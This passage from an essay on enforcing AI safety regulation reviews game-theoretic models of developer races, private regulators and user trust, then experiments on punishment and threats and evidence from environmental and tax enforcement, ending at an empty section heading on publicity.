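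Refusing still has a drawback in this model. Developers that were willing to commit also work unsafely when their rival refuses, so the refuser cannot race against someone slower. At a 50% risk, two committed developers earn 50 each, while a refuser and its rival earn 37.5 each. At a 10% risk, two developers without an agreement earn 67.5 each, so refusing is the better choice, and no punishment holds them back. Committing becomes the better choice above a 33% risk, the same point at which both developers become better off working safely. The regulator does not need to know this threshold.

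Broadly, in the simulations, open refusers take over at low risk, and developers that commit and punish cheats take over in the lower part of the dilemma zone. At higher risk, most developers work safely without making a commitment. Some cheats survive when punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows the cheat. The results are similar when an institution punishes the cheats instead.

If harm to other people is again left out, this is an argument against penalizing refusal at all. A penalty would add little in the dilemma zone, where the rival's reaction already makes refusing unattractive, and would bring back over-regulation at low risk. But suppose that at a 10% risk, unsafe work by each developer does 20 units of harm to outsiders per round. Each refuser still gains 17.5 by racing, although society loses 2.5 overall. A penalty of more than 17.5 for refusal would correct this,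 but punishing only cheats would not, since a refuser has made no promise to break.

The model also relies on the other developer abandoning safety in response. That reaction deters refusal, but if deterrence fails, both developers are unsafe instead of one. A government that wants the remaining developers to stay safe has to penalise refusal in some other way. In a larger group, a refuser could also race against several companies that still honour their agreements with each other. Han and colleagues expect the basic race to behave similarly with more developers, but they leave commitments among larger groups to later work.

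### Paying someone to watch

These models assume that someone always notices unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines who would have an incentive to look for it. It models a proposal in which a government sets safety targets and requires every AI company to hire a private regulator. Each regulator decides whether to pay for good detection methods, and the companies see its choice before deciding how safely to work.

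In Bova and colleagues' model, paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails because good detection deters companies from being unsafe. A regulator that has paid for good detection then has nobody to catch and earns nothing, so it stops investing, and the companies go back to unsafe work. Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator in advance and taking the payment back from those that miss an unsafe company. If the payment is 1.2, good detection costs an extra 1, and companies work safely only when a good regulator is watching, a regulator with good detection makes a profit of 0.2 under this scheme but loses 1 under the bounty. A regulator with poor detection that misses the unsafe companies makes nothing under either scheme.

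| Payment scheme | Good detection | Poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Payment withdrawn for each one missed | 0.2 | 0 |

Because of the selection effect, a public agency could have the same trouble if its budget depended on the fines it collected.

The advance payment must exceed the extra cost of good detection, which is set to 1 in the model, but a much larger payment keeps regulators investing in detection even where companies' extra speed is worth the risk. In the simulations, the best detection rate was around 60%. Punishment can be lighter when detection is better, as Becker's condition implies. In most of the analysis, a caught company is assumed to slow to half the safe speed. The paper regards a complete ban as unrealistic for firms with a strong foothold, citing Microsoft, which survived its competition cases.

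The scheme's benefit depends on beliefs about risk and speed. Bova and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that large language models carry a risk of disaster of about 50% and that skipping precautions makes development about four times faster. The dilemma zone then starts at a risk of 75%, so regulation would mostly slow down development that is worthwhile in the model. If harm to outsiders is large, for example a fifth of the benefit of having the technology sooner, the scheme looks much better and over-regulation matters less. Bova and colleagues note that voluntary agreements don't account for such harm, and so can't replace government targets where it exists.

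Their scheme assumes that the government can stop any company from deploying advanced AI unless it works with a regulator, a threat so strong that outright refusal never arises. The scheme also needs a government that can discover what the private regulators missed, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to provide.

### Users who check

Customers can also punish developers by leaving. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) model repeated dealings between users and AI developers, and treat trust as checking less often. A developer earns 4 each round that a user adopts its product. Making the product safe costs 0.5, and an unsafe product brings an official penalty.

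With a penalty of only 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round when users never check, more than the 3.5 a safe one earns. Users who check make up for a penalty that is far too weak on its own, because they stop using an unsafe product after the first round. Over ten rounds, the unsafe developer then averages 0.39 a round, while the safe one still earns 3.5.

Checking whether products are safe lowers users' payoff, and it seems pointless once every product is safe. When checking lowers the payoff moderately and the penalty is 0.1, the model produces cycles in which users relax, developers start cutting corners, users become watchful again, and safety recovers for a while. If the penalty is higher than the 0.5 that developers lose by being safe, they stay safe even when users trust them completely. But an official penalty that falls only on products people use has no effect once users have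 abandoned the market, so developers can remain unsafe however large the penalty is.

Bashir and colleagues treat the penalty as a fixed amount that every unsafe developer pays when a user adopts its product. They assume that the threat is credible, since no regulator in the model can hesitate or run out of money. Users in the model can also tell whether a product was safe once they check it, which is more plausible for wrong answers than for a rare catastrophic failure.

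### A minimum standard that lowers safety

Even a credible penalty can reduce safety if it enforces a standard aimed at the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts the developer's product for a particular use, such as medical screening. The developer sets an initial level of safety, the specialist raises it further, and the two share the revenue. Customers pay more for safer products, and each additional increase in safety costs more than the last.

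In a simple case, revenue equals the final level of safety, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, leaving a profit of 0.1875.

Now a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.49, which it already exceeds. With this rule in place, the developer can add nothing and leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist spends about 0.240 to reach 0.49 and receives 0.245, just enough to stay in business. The developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and safety falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues find the same fall in safety with this minimum in their own example, where the companies also bargain over how to divide the revenue.

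| Minimum for the specialist | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.297 |

With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 backfires, and the lowest of these does the most damage. Below 0.375, the developer would lose too much revenue by doing nothing.

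Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this form has some weak minimum that backfires, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't make any product that reaches the market less safe, so a harmful minimum must lie below that level. If the specialist chose to exceed such a minimum, the outcome would also have been possible without regulation, and the developer had already picked its favourite of those outcomes. The developer therefore changes its behaviour only to make the specialist meet the minimum exactly. It then contributes as little as it can without driving the specialist out, since further effort would cost it money without making the final product safer.

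The last step compares the revenue the developer loses with the costs it saves. If the minimum is only slightly below the old level of safety, the developer loses almost no revenue but saves a substantial part of its costs. So there is always a minimum close enough to the old level to make the switch worthwhile.

The remedy is to regulate both companies. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Without regulation, each does too little because it bears the full cost of its own effort but receives only half of the resulting revenue. A promise alone wouldn't fix this, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by stopping at 0.75, where its profit is 0.3125. An expected penalty of more than 0.0625 would make stopping there less profitable than complying, so both companies have reason to support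 penalties that apply to them.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. If they paid nothing for it, neither company would add any without regulation, so a minimum would have no existing safety effort to reduce. The developer also has to move first and know that the specialist will obey the rule. If it expected the specialist to ignore the minimum, it would have no reason to cut its own effort, so in this model a more credible threat makes the damage more likely. When companies could also invest in performance, a search of nearly 50,000 simulated games still found cases where regulation backfired.

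### How large a fine can be

Larger fines deter more cheating, but they can also drive honest developers away from a voluntary agreement if inspectors sometimes accuse the wrong company. In a hypothetical example, working safely costs a member 4 units, and inspectors fine 45% of cheats and wrongly fine 5% of honest members. Cheating therefore raises the chance of a fine by 40 percentage points, so the fine must exceed 10 units to make honesty cheaper than cheating.

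Membership is worth 8 if every developer joins and proportionately less if fewer do. The benefit might come from shared safety research, or from customers who buy only from members. When every developer has joined, an honest member gains 8, pays 4 for safety and expects to lose 5% of the fine, so it stays as long as the fine is below 80. The workable range for the fine is between 10 and 80.

A penalty R for staying outside raises the upper limit on the fine because members who leave must pay it. An honest member stays as long as 5% of the fine is less than 4 + R. The penalty also reduces the share of developers that must join before the others want to follow. With a fine of 20, membership costs 4 for safety plus 1 in expected wrongful fines, so that share is (5 − R)/8.

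| Penalty for staying outside (R) | Highest workable fine if everyone joins | Share that must join first, with a fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 62.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 140 | 25% |
| 5 | 180 | 0% |

A penalty of 1 is much too small to force a developer to spend 4 on safety, but it lowers the required share from 62.5% to 50%. Once every developer has joined, membership is worthwhile even without the penalty. The penalty may therefore be needed only at the start, and if developers expect each other to join, none of them incurs it.

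Poor inspection can leave no workable level for the fine. If inspectors wrongly fined 25% of honest members, cheating would raise the chance of a fine by only 20 percentage points. The fine would have to exceed 20 to stop cheating but stay below 16 to keep honest members, so no fine would work. Adding a penalty of 2 for staying outside would make fines between 20 and 24 workable, but honest members would then expect to lose at least 5 each in wrongful fines. Improving the inspectors would be fairer than adding this penalty.

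If the fine for cheating is too low, R, the penalty for staying outside the agreement, leads developers to join and cheat. With a fine of 8, a cheat expects to lose 3.6, while an honest member expects to lose 4.4 (4 for safety and 0.4 in wrongful fines). Setting R at 4 would therefore make every developer join, but they would all cheat and be no safer than before.

All of this assumes that outsiders don't share the benefits of the agreement. If its main benefit is a calmer race, a refuser gains from that too, possibly more than the members do. R would then have to cover the whole cost of membership, which is 5 when the fine is 20, no matter how many others had joined.

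### Tax credits and public contracts instead of penalties

A government could instead reward compliance, for example by offering a tax credit for safety testing or favoring compliant developers when it buys AI. A developer that expects to gain from a standard has less reason to leave the country or fight the rule in court. Wrongly denying an honest developer a credit also does less harm than wrongly fining it, so small companies need not fear that an inspector's mistake will ruin them. Han and colleagues also found that rewards didn't hold back fast development where the risk was low.

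The drawback of rewards is that they must be paid to every developer that complies, whereas penalties cost money to impose only when a developer refuses. Suppose meeting a standard costs each of ten developers 4 units, and seven would have met it anyway. A credit covering that cost for all ten would total 40 units and change three decisions. A credible threat could change the same three for little more than the cost of inspection.

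In the race model, safe work costs only 1 a round, so a tax credit that repaid the entire cost would hardly change anything, and the safe developer would still finish second. At a 50% risk, the credit would have to exceed about 31 a round to close the gap, as would a fine. Once all developers were safe, the government would collect no fines but would have to keep paying the credit to every developer. Rewards that save time, such as quicker approval or access to computing power for developers that meet the standard, should be more effective in such a race.

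Giving compliant developers preference in public contracts costs the government less if their bids are about as good as the others, because it was going to buy something anyway. But the preference gives no incentive to a developer that doesn't want government work, and a developer that already depends on such contracts will see it as a threat to take them away.

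## Experiments on threatened punishment

In these models, developers comply whenever doing so gives them a higher payoff, and neither resentment of a threat nor guilt about breaking a rule affects their choice. Experiments can test whether real people behave this way by threatening some participants with punishment and not others.

### Giving people the power to punish

Many laboratory tests use a *public goods game*. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, had 112 students play it in groups of four. Each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a shared project. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole receives 1.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends up with 32 tokens. If one player keeps all 20 while the others contribute everything,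 that player ends up with 44 and the others with 24 each. As in the AI race, each player does better by not cooperating, but all of them do better if everyone cooperates.

The students played ten rounds of this game and ten rounds of a version with a second stage, in which they saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to punish one another. One punishment point cut the target's income for that round by 10% and cost the punisher 1 token, while ten points cost 30. In some sessions the groups stayed together throughout, and in others the experimenters reshuffled them after every round.

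| Average contribution out of 20 | No punishment, all rounds | Punishment, all rounds | No punishment, last round | Punishment, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The students punished free riders, the players who contributed less than the others, even in the last round, and punished them more the further their contributions fell below the group's average. Backward induction, however, predicts that punishment should make no difference, because players in the last round are in the same position as the regulator with only one case.

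Fehr and Gächter think anger makes the threat of punishment credible. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 tokens when everyone else had contributed between 14 and 18. The median anger was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7. When people imagined being the free rider, they expected even more anger from the others, a median of 7.

Part of the rise in contributions came before anyone had punished anyone. Some sessions began with ten rounds without punishment, and contributions jumped as soon as players learned that the next ten would include it. In groups that stayed together, this jump took contributions above their level in the first round of the session. In sessions that began with punishment, contributions dropped immediately when it was removed.

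The rest of the rise came as players used their power to punish. In the groups that stayed together, players who were punished after contributing less than the full 20 tokens gave more in the next round 89% of the time. The average increase was 4.6 tokens.

In the first round, groups that could punish earned about 40% less than groups that couldn't. Groups that stayed together overtook those without punishment by the fourth round, but reshuffled groups needed nine rounds. By the end, punishment had raised earnings by about 20% in the groups that stayed together and 10% in the reshuffled ones. Fehr and Gächter conclude that players had to punish to make the threat fully credible. If regulation works the same way, a regulator that hopes never to impose a sanction may still have to impose several early on.

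### Announcing the punishment first

Players in that experiment could punish but couldn't say beforehand what they would punish. Masclet, Noussair and Villeval (2013) added announcements to the same game in *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments*. In their experiment, 200 students in Rennes, France, played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. Before each round, every player stated how many points, from 0 to 10, they would assign to someone for each possible contribution from 0 to 20 tokens. The others saw the combined threats before contributing, but players didn't have to carry out their threats.

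On average, each player threatened to assign 7.3 punishment points to someone who contributed nothing. Each point cost the punisher 1 token and the target 2, so if all three other players carried out their threats, the target would lose about 44 tokens, more than twice what they started with. Even a player who contributed 19 of their 20 tokens faced an average threat of 3.8 points from each of the others.

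Masclet and colleagues also ran sessions with weaker punishment, in which each punishment point took only 1 token from the target. In a third version of the game, players could see whether others had carried out their threats and could then punish a second time.

| | No announcements | Threats | Threats, with bluffs visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, strong punishment | 16.1 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
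| Contribution, weak punishment | 10.1 | 11.5 | 8.9 |
| Final earnings, strong punishment | 25.8 | 25.5 | 23.2 |
| Final earnings, weak punishment | 22.4 | 23.0 | 16.3 |

When punishment was strong, announcing threats raised contributions by about 2 tokens. The gain appeared from the start of the game, so at least some of it came before any punishment. It was much smaller than the gain from the power to punish in Fehr and Gächter's groups, although contributions without announcements were already 16 tokens and had little room to rise. The statistical evidence is borderline, because a difference this large would occur by chance about 6% of the time if announcements had no effect.

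Players who could make threats still used actual punishment, assigning an average of 0.61 points compared with 0.42 for players who couldn't, a difference that may be due to chance. Over the whole game, the cost of punishing cancelled out the benefit of higher contributions. Players who could make threats earned more only towards the end, with about 29 tokens a round compared with 27. When punishment was weak, threats clearly raised contributions only in the first ten rounds.

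Much of the threatened punishment was never carried out. Players who contributed at least 14 tokens less than their group's average were threatened with about 8 points of punishment but received about 4. In the basic threat version, players couldn't see how harshly others had punished the rest of the group, so they had trouble telling how often people were bluffing.

When Masclet and colleagues made the bluffs visible, players punished those who hadn't carried out their threats. The bluffers then made milder threats, contributions fell back to 16, and earnings fell below those in the game without announcements. It isn't clear how much of this came from exposing the bluffs, because players also had a second chance to spend tokens to hurt one another. But a regulator often makes threats and issues fines publicly, so it probably can't bluff as easily as the students could.

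In about 12% of cases, players threatened even those who contributed all 20 tokens. Players who received these threats contributed less, which supports Schelling's point about sparing those who comply.

### When a threat lowers cooperation

A threat can also make people less willing to cooperate. Fehr and Rockenbach (2003), in *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism*, paired University of Bonn students as investor and trustee and gave each 10 units of money. The investor could send some to the trustee and ask for a certain amount back. The experimenters tripled whatever the investor sent, and the trustee decided how much to return. Each pair played once and anonymously, so a trustee who returned nothing did not have to fear revenge.

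In one version, the investor could also threaten the trustee with a fine of 4 for returning less than requested. The investor had to decide at the start whether to threaten the fine, and the trustee knew the decision before returning any money.

| | Pairs | Investor sent | Trustee returned | Investor's final earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine available | 24 | 6.5 | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Investor threatened the fine | 30 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 9.2 |
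| Investor could threaten it but did not | 15 | 8.7 | 12.5 | 13.8 |

Trustees returned the most when the investor could have threatened a fine but chose not to, partly because these investors had sent more money. Trustees knew only how much the investor had sent, how much the investor wanted back and whether there was a fine, so Fehr and Rockenbach could adjust for the first two. They still found that threatening the fine reduced the amount returned by about 4.6.

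The fine was only 4, so a selfish trustee would return at most 4 to avoid it, which is less than most trustees returned without a fine. Suppose a trustee has received 30 and the investor wants 20 back. Returning 20 leaves the trustee with 20, including the original 10, while returning nothing and paying the fine leaves 36. A fine of 25 would have made returning the 20 the cheaper choice, but the experiment can't show what would have happened with a fine that large.

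Trustees' reactions also depended on how much the investor asked for. Returning two-thirds of the tripled money would give both players equal earnings. When investors asked for no more than this, threatening a fine lowered the share returned from 43% to 35%, a drop that could be due to chance. When they asked for more, the threat lowered the share returned from 60% to 22%, and almost half of the threatened trustees returned nothing.

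Fehr and Rockenbach think this explains why punishment worked in the public goods game. Players in that game punished people who were taking advantage of the group, whereas these investors used the fine to take more for themselves. A government that enforced the same safety standard on every developer would be more like the players, but a foreign developer that saw the standard as a way to help its local competitors would see the government as more like the investors.

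People made threats even when they knew that threats had backfired. Fehr and Rockenbach repeated the experiment with 50 new pairs, after showing the investors how trustees had behaved with and without the fine. About two-thirds of the investors threatened the fine, the same proportion as before. Fehr and Rockenbach attribute this to a desire to punish cheats, even at a cost. Officials may feel the same desire, so the fact that a government keeps making threats is poor evidence that they work.

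### When a fine becomes a price

Small fines can also backfire outside the laboratory. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes arrived late and forced a teacher to stay after closing time. For four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. For the next 12 weeks, six of the centres charged parents 10 shekels each time they were more than ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

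One explanation is that the fine replaced guilt. Suppose an extra half hour at work is worth 11 shekels to a parent, but the parent would give up 12 to avoid the guilt of keeping the teacher waiting. Without a fine, the parent arrives on time. If a fine of 10 shekels makes lateness feel like a service the parent is buying, the guilt disappears and the parent stays at work, because the half hour is worth more than the fine. Dropping the fine doesn't necessarily bring the guilt back.

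The original agreement with the centre didn't say what would happen to parents who were often late, and some may have worried that the centre would eventually turn their child away. The fine of 10 shekels may also have led parents to think the consequences were mild. Gneezy and Rustichini emphasize this kind of explanation, in which a penalty changes what people know about their situation.

How regulators should penalise AI developers depends on which explanation is right. If fines weaken a developer's own sense of obligation, regulators should keep explaining why safety tests matter, even when they can also punish developers for skipping them. If developers instead learn from fines how mild the consequences are, regulators should make the first penalty large or make clear that worse will follow. Developers can see from SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation how large a penalty can be,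 just as parents could see from the day-care centres' fine what they would pay for being late.

When a French city fined parents for late collection, lateness fell, whereas in Haifa it had risen. The city had involved parents in designing the scheme and had stressed the burden on staff. The fine increased with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. This was not a randomised trial, and the city introduced these measures together, so it is unclear which mattered most.

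### Warning letters

Field trials can test official threats on people who have real money at stake. *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field* (2013) describes a trial that Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler ran with the agency that collects television licence fees in Austria. They randomly varied the letters the agency sent to more than 50,000 people it suspected of not paying. Some letters stressed the high risk of detection and the legal consequences, while others appealed to morality or described how most people behaved. Another group received no letter.

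Receiving any letter greatly increased the number of people who registered to pay in the following weeks. The threat raised the number somewhat further, but the moral appeal did not. Most of the effect therefore came from people learning that the agency had noticed them. A frontier developer is unlikely to respond this way, because it has lawyers who keep track of the rules and already knows the regulator is watching.

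A trial in Minnesota found that the threat of a tax audit led some people to pay more and others to pay less. *Taxpayer Response to an Increased Probability of Audit* (Slemrod, Blumenthal and Christian, 2001) reports that in 1995 the state wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers before they filed, warning that it would examine their returns closely. Compared with taxpayers who received no letter, those on low and middle incomes increased their payments from the year before. The increase was largest among people with more opportunity to evade tax, such as the self-employed. The trial covered only one year's returns, so it can't show how long the effect lasted.

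High-income taxpayers who received the letter reported owing less tax than those who did not. Slemrod and colleagues suggest that these taxpayers expected to negotiate with the auditors and so started with a low offer. Large AI companies may behave more like them than like other taxpayers, since they can afford lawyers and often have room to argue about what a standard requires. A developer facing a credible threat might prepare a stronger defence of its existing tests instead of running better ones.

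### Extra inspections for factories

Two trials with polluting firms are closer to AI regulation because their targets were businesses. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports one of them, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat on a sample of 960 industrial plants. For about two years, the regulator inspected a randomly chosen half of the plants roughly twice as often as before. These plants complied with pollution limits only slightly more often than the others.

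The extra inspections had little effect partly because the regulator saved its heaviest penalties for extreme polluters. For example, if a plant's yearly chance of an inspection rises from 40% to 80%, but the regulator punishes only 5% of the violations it finds, the chance of punishment rises only from 2% to 4%. The trial also assigned the extra visits at random, whereas the regulator normally visited the plants it suspected most. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

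Better information about violations had a larger effect. In another two-year trial in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues changed how plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Normally, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. The auditors reported more honestly and the plants polluted less. Bova and colleagues' proposal for private AI regulators could have the same conflict of interest if developers choose and pay the firms that inspect them.

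In *Monitoring and Enforcement of Environmental Regulations* (2013), Telle tested the effect of announcing inspections in Norway separately from the effect of the inspections themselves. Telling firms that the environmental regulator would inspect them more often had no detectable effect on compliance, but firms that were inspected complied much better afterwards. The experiment was small, so it could have missed a modest effect of the announcement. Telle also found that inspectors who visited a site discovered more violations than firms reported when they inspected themselves, which suggests that any AI standard relying on developers' own reports could miss violations.

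The Norwegian result fits Tyler's argument about the effect of experiencing a sanction, and it is discouraging for a regulator that hopes to rely on announcements alone. But the firms heard only that inspections would become more frequent, which is vaguer than a threat to withdraw a particular product on a particular date.

### Language models as players

*Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) used language models instead of people to play the roles of AI developers, regulators and users. Several of its researchers also developed the race and trust models. The language models tended to be less trusting and less cooperative than the mathematical theory predicted, and the results varied from one language model to another.

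Simulations with language models are weak evidence about how companies would behave. A language model loses nothing when it is fined in a game, and it may have learned from its training text how such games usually go. Its choices can also change with the wording of the instructions or the personality researchers assign it. In a company, executives, lawyers, investors and staff with careers and money at stake argue over whether to refuse a standard. The simulations are cheap, however, so they may help researchers find confusing rules in a human experiment before paying participants.

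### From students and factories to a few large developers

The public goods games resemble the AI industry in some ways. Both have only a few players, and each player can see much of what the others do and suffers if the others hold back. But in the games, the players punish each other, and their anger makes their threats credible. A regulator needs another source of credibility, such as its reputation or an automatic penalty, although public anger may push it to act.

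The students also had few ways to fight back, since they couldn't leave the game, lobby for different rules or find out who had punished them. Masclet and colleagues mention other experiments in which players could identify and retaliate against their punishers, which tended to cancel out the benefit of punishment. A large developer knows which agency has fined it, and can take the agency to court, ask politicians to cut the agency's budget or delay a product that local users want.

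The sums were also small. Students in Rennes took home an average of 14 euros, so expressing anger by punishing a free rider cost them little. Companies with billions at stake might calculate more carefully and resent threats less, in which case the simple models would fit them better than they fit students. But resentment could still matter if executives feel that a government is singling them out, or if safety staff lose arguments once managers treat a fine as a business expense.

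An experiment on refusal by the developers themselves would be very hard to run. With six frontier developers, a government could threaten three at random. Suppose those three complied and the other three refused. Even this result, the clearest possible, would be only moderately convincing. There are 20 ways to choose three developers out of six, so if three had been going to comply anyway, the government would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking exactly those three. The other three would also hear about the threats and might comply because they expected to be next.

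Regulators could learn more by randomising across models within each company. As in Minnesota, they could warn developers that they would closely examine some randomly chosen releases, and compare the safety tests for those releases with the tests for the rest. Six companies with four releases each would provide 24 cases instead of six. This would measure how warnings affect the care that developers take after accepting a standard. Regulators would learn much less about open refusal, because a company that refuses a standard usually refuses it for all its models at once.

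## What happened when regulators punished other industries

In the 1970s and 1980s, most American firms obeyed pollution rules that, by Becker's reasoning, they should have broken. Inspectors rarely came, they seldom punished the violations they found, and the expected fine was small compared with the cost of complying. Economists call this the *Harrington paradox*, after Winston Harrington, who described it in 1988. AI regulators will probably also have few inspectors and fines that look small to the companies paying them, so it matters how environmental agencies got firms to comply and whether the firms complied as much as the records suggest.

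### Why firms might obey when fines are small

Harrington's explanation was that regulators treat firms differently according to their records. In his model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group and a strict group, and moves them between the two depending on what inspectors find. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on students with these numbers:

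| | Lenient group | Strict group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection each round | 20% | 50% |
| Fine if the inspector finds a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine for violating | 10 | 150 |
| What else an inspection can lead to | Violators move to the strict group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of returning to the lenient group |

Suppose complying costs 200 a round. The expected fine in the strict group is only 150, so a firm that considered only the current round would violate. But after each round there is a 90% chance of another. A firm that keeps violating never leaves the strict group and expects to pay 1,500 in fines before the game ends. If it complies until the regulator moves it to the lenient group and then violates again, it expects to pay about 877 in total. With these numbers, a firm in the strict group would comply at any cost up to about 352 a round, more than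 twice the expected fine.

Economists call this effect *leverage*, and it depends on the reward as well as the punishment. If compliant firms had only a 10% chance of release after an inspection, they would comply only when compliance cost about 172 or less.

The model still explains less compliance than the paradox seems to require. The firm in this example breaks the rules whenever it is in the lenient group, which is about 69% of the time. It would always comply only if complying cost less than 10, the expected fine in that group.

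Cason and Gangadharan's 114 students responded in the direction Harrington predicted, but less sharply. When complying cost 200 and the chance of release was 90%, Harrington's model predicted that nobody in the lenient group would comply and everybody in the strict group would. The actual compliance rates were 11% and 63%. Some evidence suggests that real regulators behave like the one in the model. Cason and Gangadharan cite Helland's study of American pulp and paper firms, which found that a firm caught in violation could expect more frequent inspections for the next three to six months.

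### Escalating penalties for air pollution

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how much this kind of sorting achieves under the US Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and its state counterparts treat a plant with an unresolved violation as a regular violator. If the violations are serious or repeated, the regulators can classify the plant as a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines. The plant leaves this status only by resolving every outstanding violation.

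The records cover more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013.

| Per quarter | In compliance | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Chance of a fine | 0.15% | 2.75% | 11.9% |
| Average fine, including quarters with none | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
| Chance of investing in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

These averages can't prove that regulators punish plants for their records, because high priority violators may also commit worse violations. The history of one Texas oil refinery is clearer evidence. In 2011, workers closed a valve that should have stayed open, the resulting leak released benzene, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The next year it had a minor release similar to several earlier ones, but this time the regulator doubled the fine because of the refinery's status. The refinery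 made two investments in pollution control and returned to normal regulatory treatment in 2013.

Blundell and colleagues modelled each plant as deciding every quarter whether to make such an investment, and inferred from those decisions how much plants wanted to avoid each penalty. For an average plant, high priority status was as unwelcome as a fine of $10,900 a quarter, not counting the actual fines and inspections. They suggest the status may damage a plant's reputation and its relations with its neighbours.

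They then simulated a policy that fined all violators alike, whatever their status. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage rose by 164%. To keep pollution at its actual level, regulators had to collect more than six times as much in fines. Escalation works better because regulators don't know what it would cost each plant to clean up. Plants with low cleanup costs invest while the penalties are still low, and the heavy penalties fall only on those that hold out. Making the escalation steeper had little further effect.

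These are simulations, since the EPA never abandoned escalation. They assume that plants plan ahead and would respond to a different policy as their past decisions suggest. They also compare two ways of imposing fines, so they can't show how much pollution there would be without fines.

### Whether the firms really obeyed

EPA records list plants as compliant 95.6% of the time. But a plant counts as compliant until an inspector finds a violation or the plant reports one, and inspectors visited most compliant plants less than once a year. Undetected cheating might therefore explain part of the Harrington paradox.

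The paradox may also depend on what counts as compliance. Norway, like the United States, had few inspections, few fines and few serious violations. *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006) found that minor violations, which the authorities rarely punished, were common there. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of punishment. On this account, firms were behaving roughly as Becker would expect, and the paradox came from lumping the two kinds of violation together.

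Data from paper mills provide the best reply to the worry about undetected cheating. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) covers 217 American mills that had to report their water pollution every month, whether or not an inspector came. If mills were lying, their reported pollution should have risen in months when an inspector was there to check. It did not rise significantly, even in the year after a fine, when mills had the most reason to hide violations. Employees who falsified a report also risked prison, whereas the company paid the fine for pollution.

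The test could miss false reports because inspectors discussed their plans with managers before a visit. A mill could have cut its pollution for the visit and reported honestly, then polluted and lied for the rest of the year. Caution is also warranted because auditors in Gujarat reported false readings and Norwegian inspectors found more violations than firms had reported. Self-reports seem more trustworthy when the law punishes individuals for lying and inspectors can take their own measurements.

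### The effect of one mill's fine on the others

Shimshack and Ward mainly studied general deterrence. The mills in their study committed 423 recorded violations and received only 24 fines, averaging $48,000. In the year after a state fined one mill, the probability of a violation fell by about 64% across all mills in that state. The reduction was about 27% in the second year. The fined mill improved only slightly more than the others.

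In a hypothetical state with ten mills that each commit two violations a year, a fine on one mill would prevent about 13 of the 20 violations, but only one or two of those would be at the fined mill. A researcher who studied only that mill would miss nine-tenths of the benefit.

To separate the effect of a fine from other causes, Shimshack and Ward compared each state with itself over time, which ruled out permanent differences between strict and lax states, or clean and dirty ones, as the explanation. They also adjusted for the season, paper prices, output, local unemployment and each mill's average record. A cruder comparison without any of these adjustments gave almost the same result: states had 62% fewer violations in years following a fine than in other years. Some states may have begun fining mills as part of a broader crackdown that would have deterred violations anyway. With only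 24 fines, a few such cases could substantially affect the result.

Whether regulators issued a fine mattered much more than its size. A fine that was 1% larger reduced violations by only about 0.11%. Milder measures, such as formal notices of noncompliance, had no detectable effect on the mill that received them or on its neighbours. An additional inspection did reduce violations, but by less than an additional fine, and the effect soon faded.

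In a later study, Shimshack and Ward found that enforcement can also lead mills that already meet their limits to pollute less. Discharges vary unpredictably, so a mill that has become more worried about fines may want a wider safety margin. An AI developer that couldn't predict exactly how its model would score on a required test might want one too.

### Publicity for safety violations

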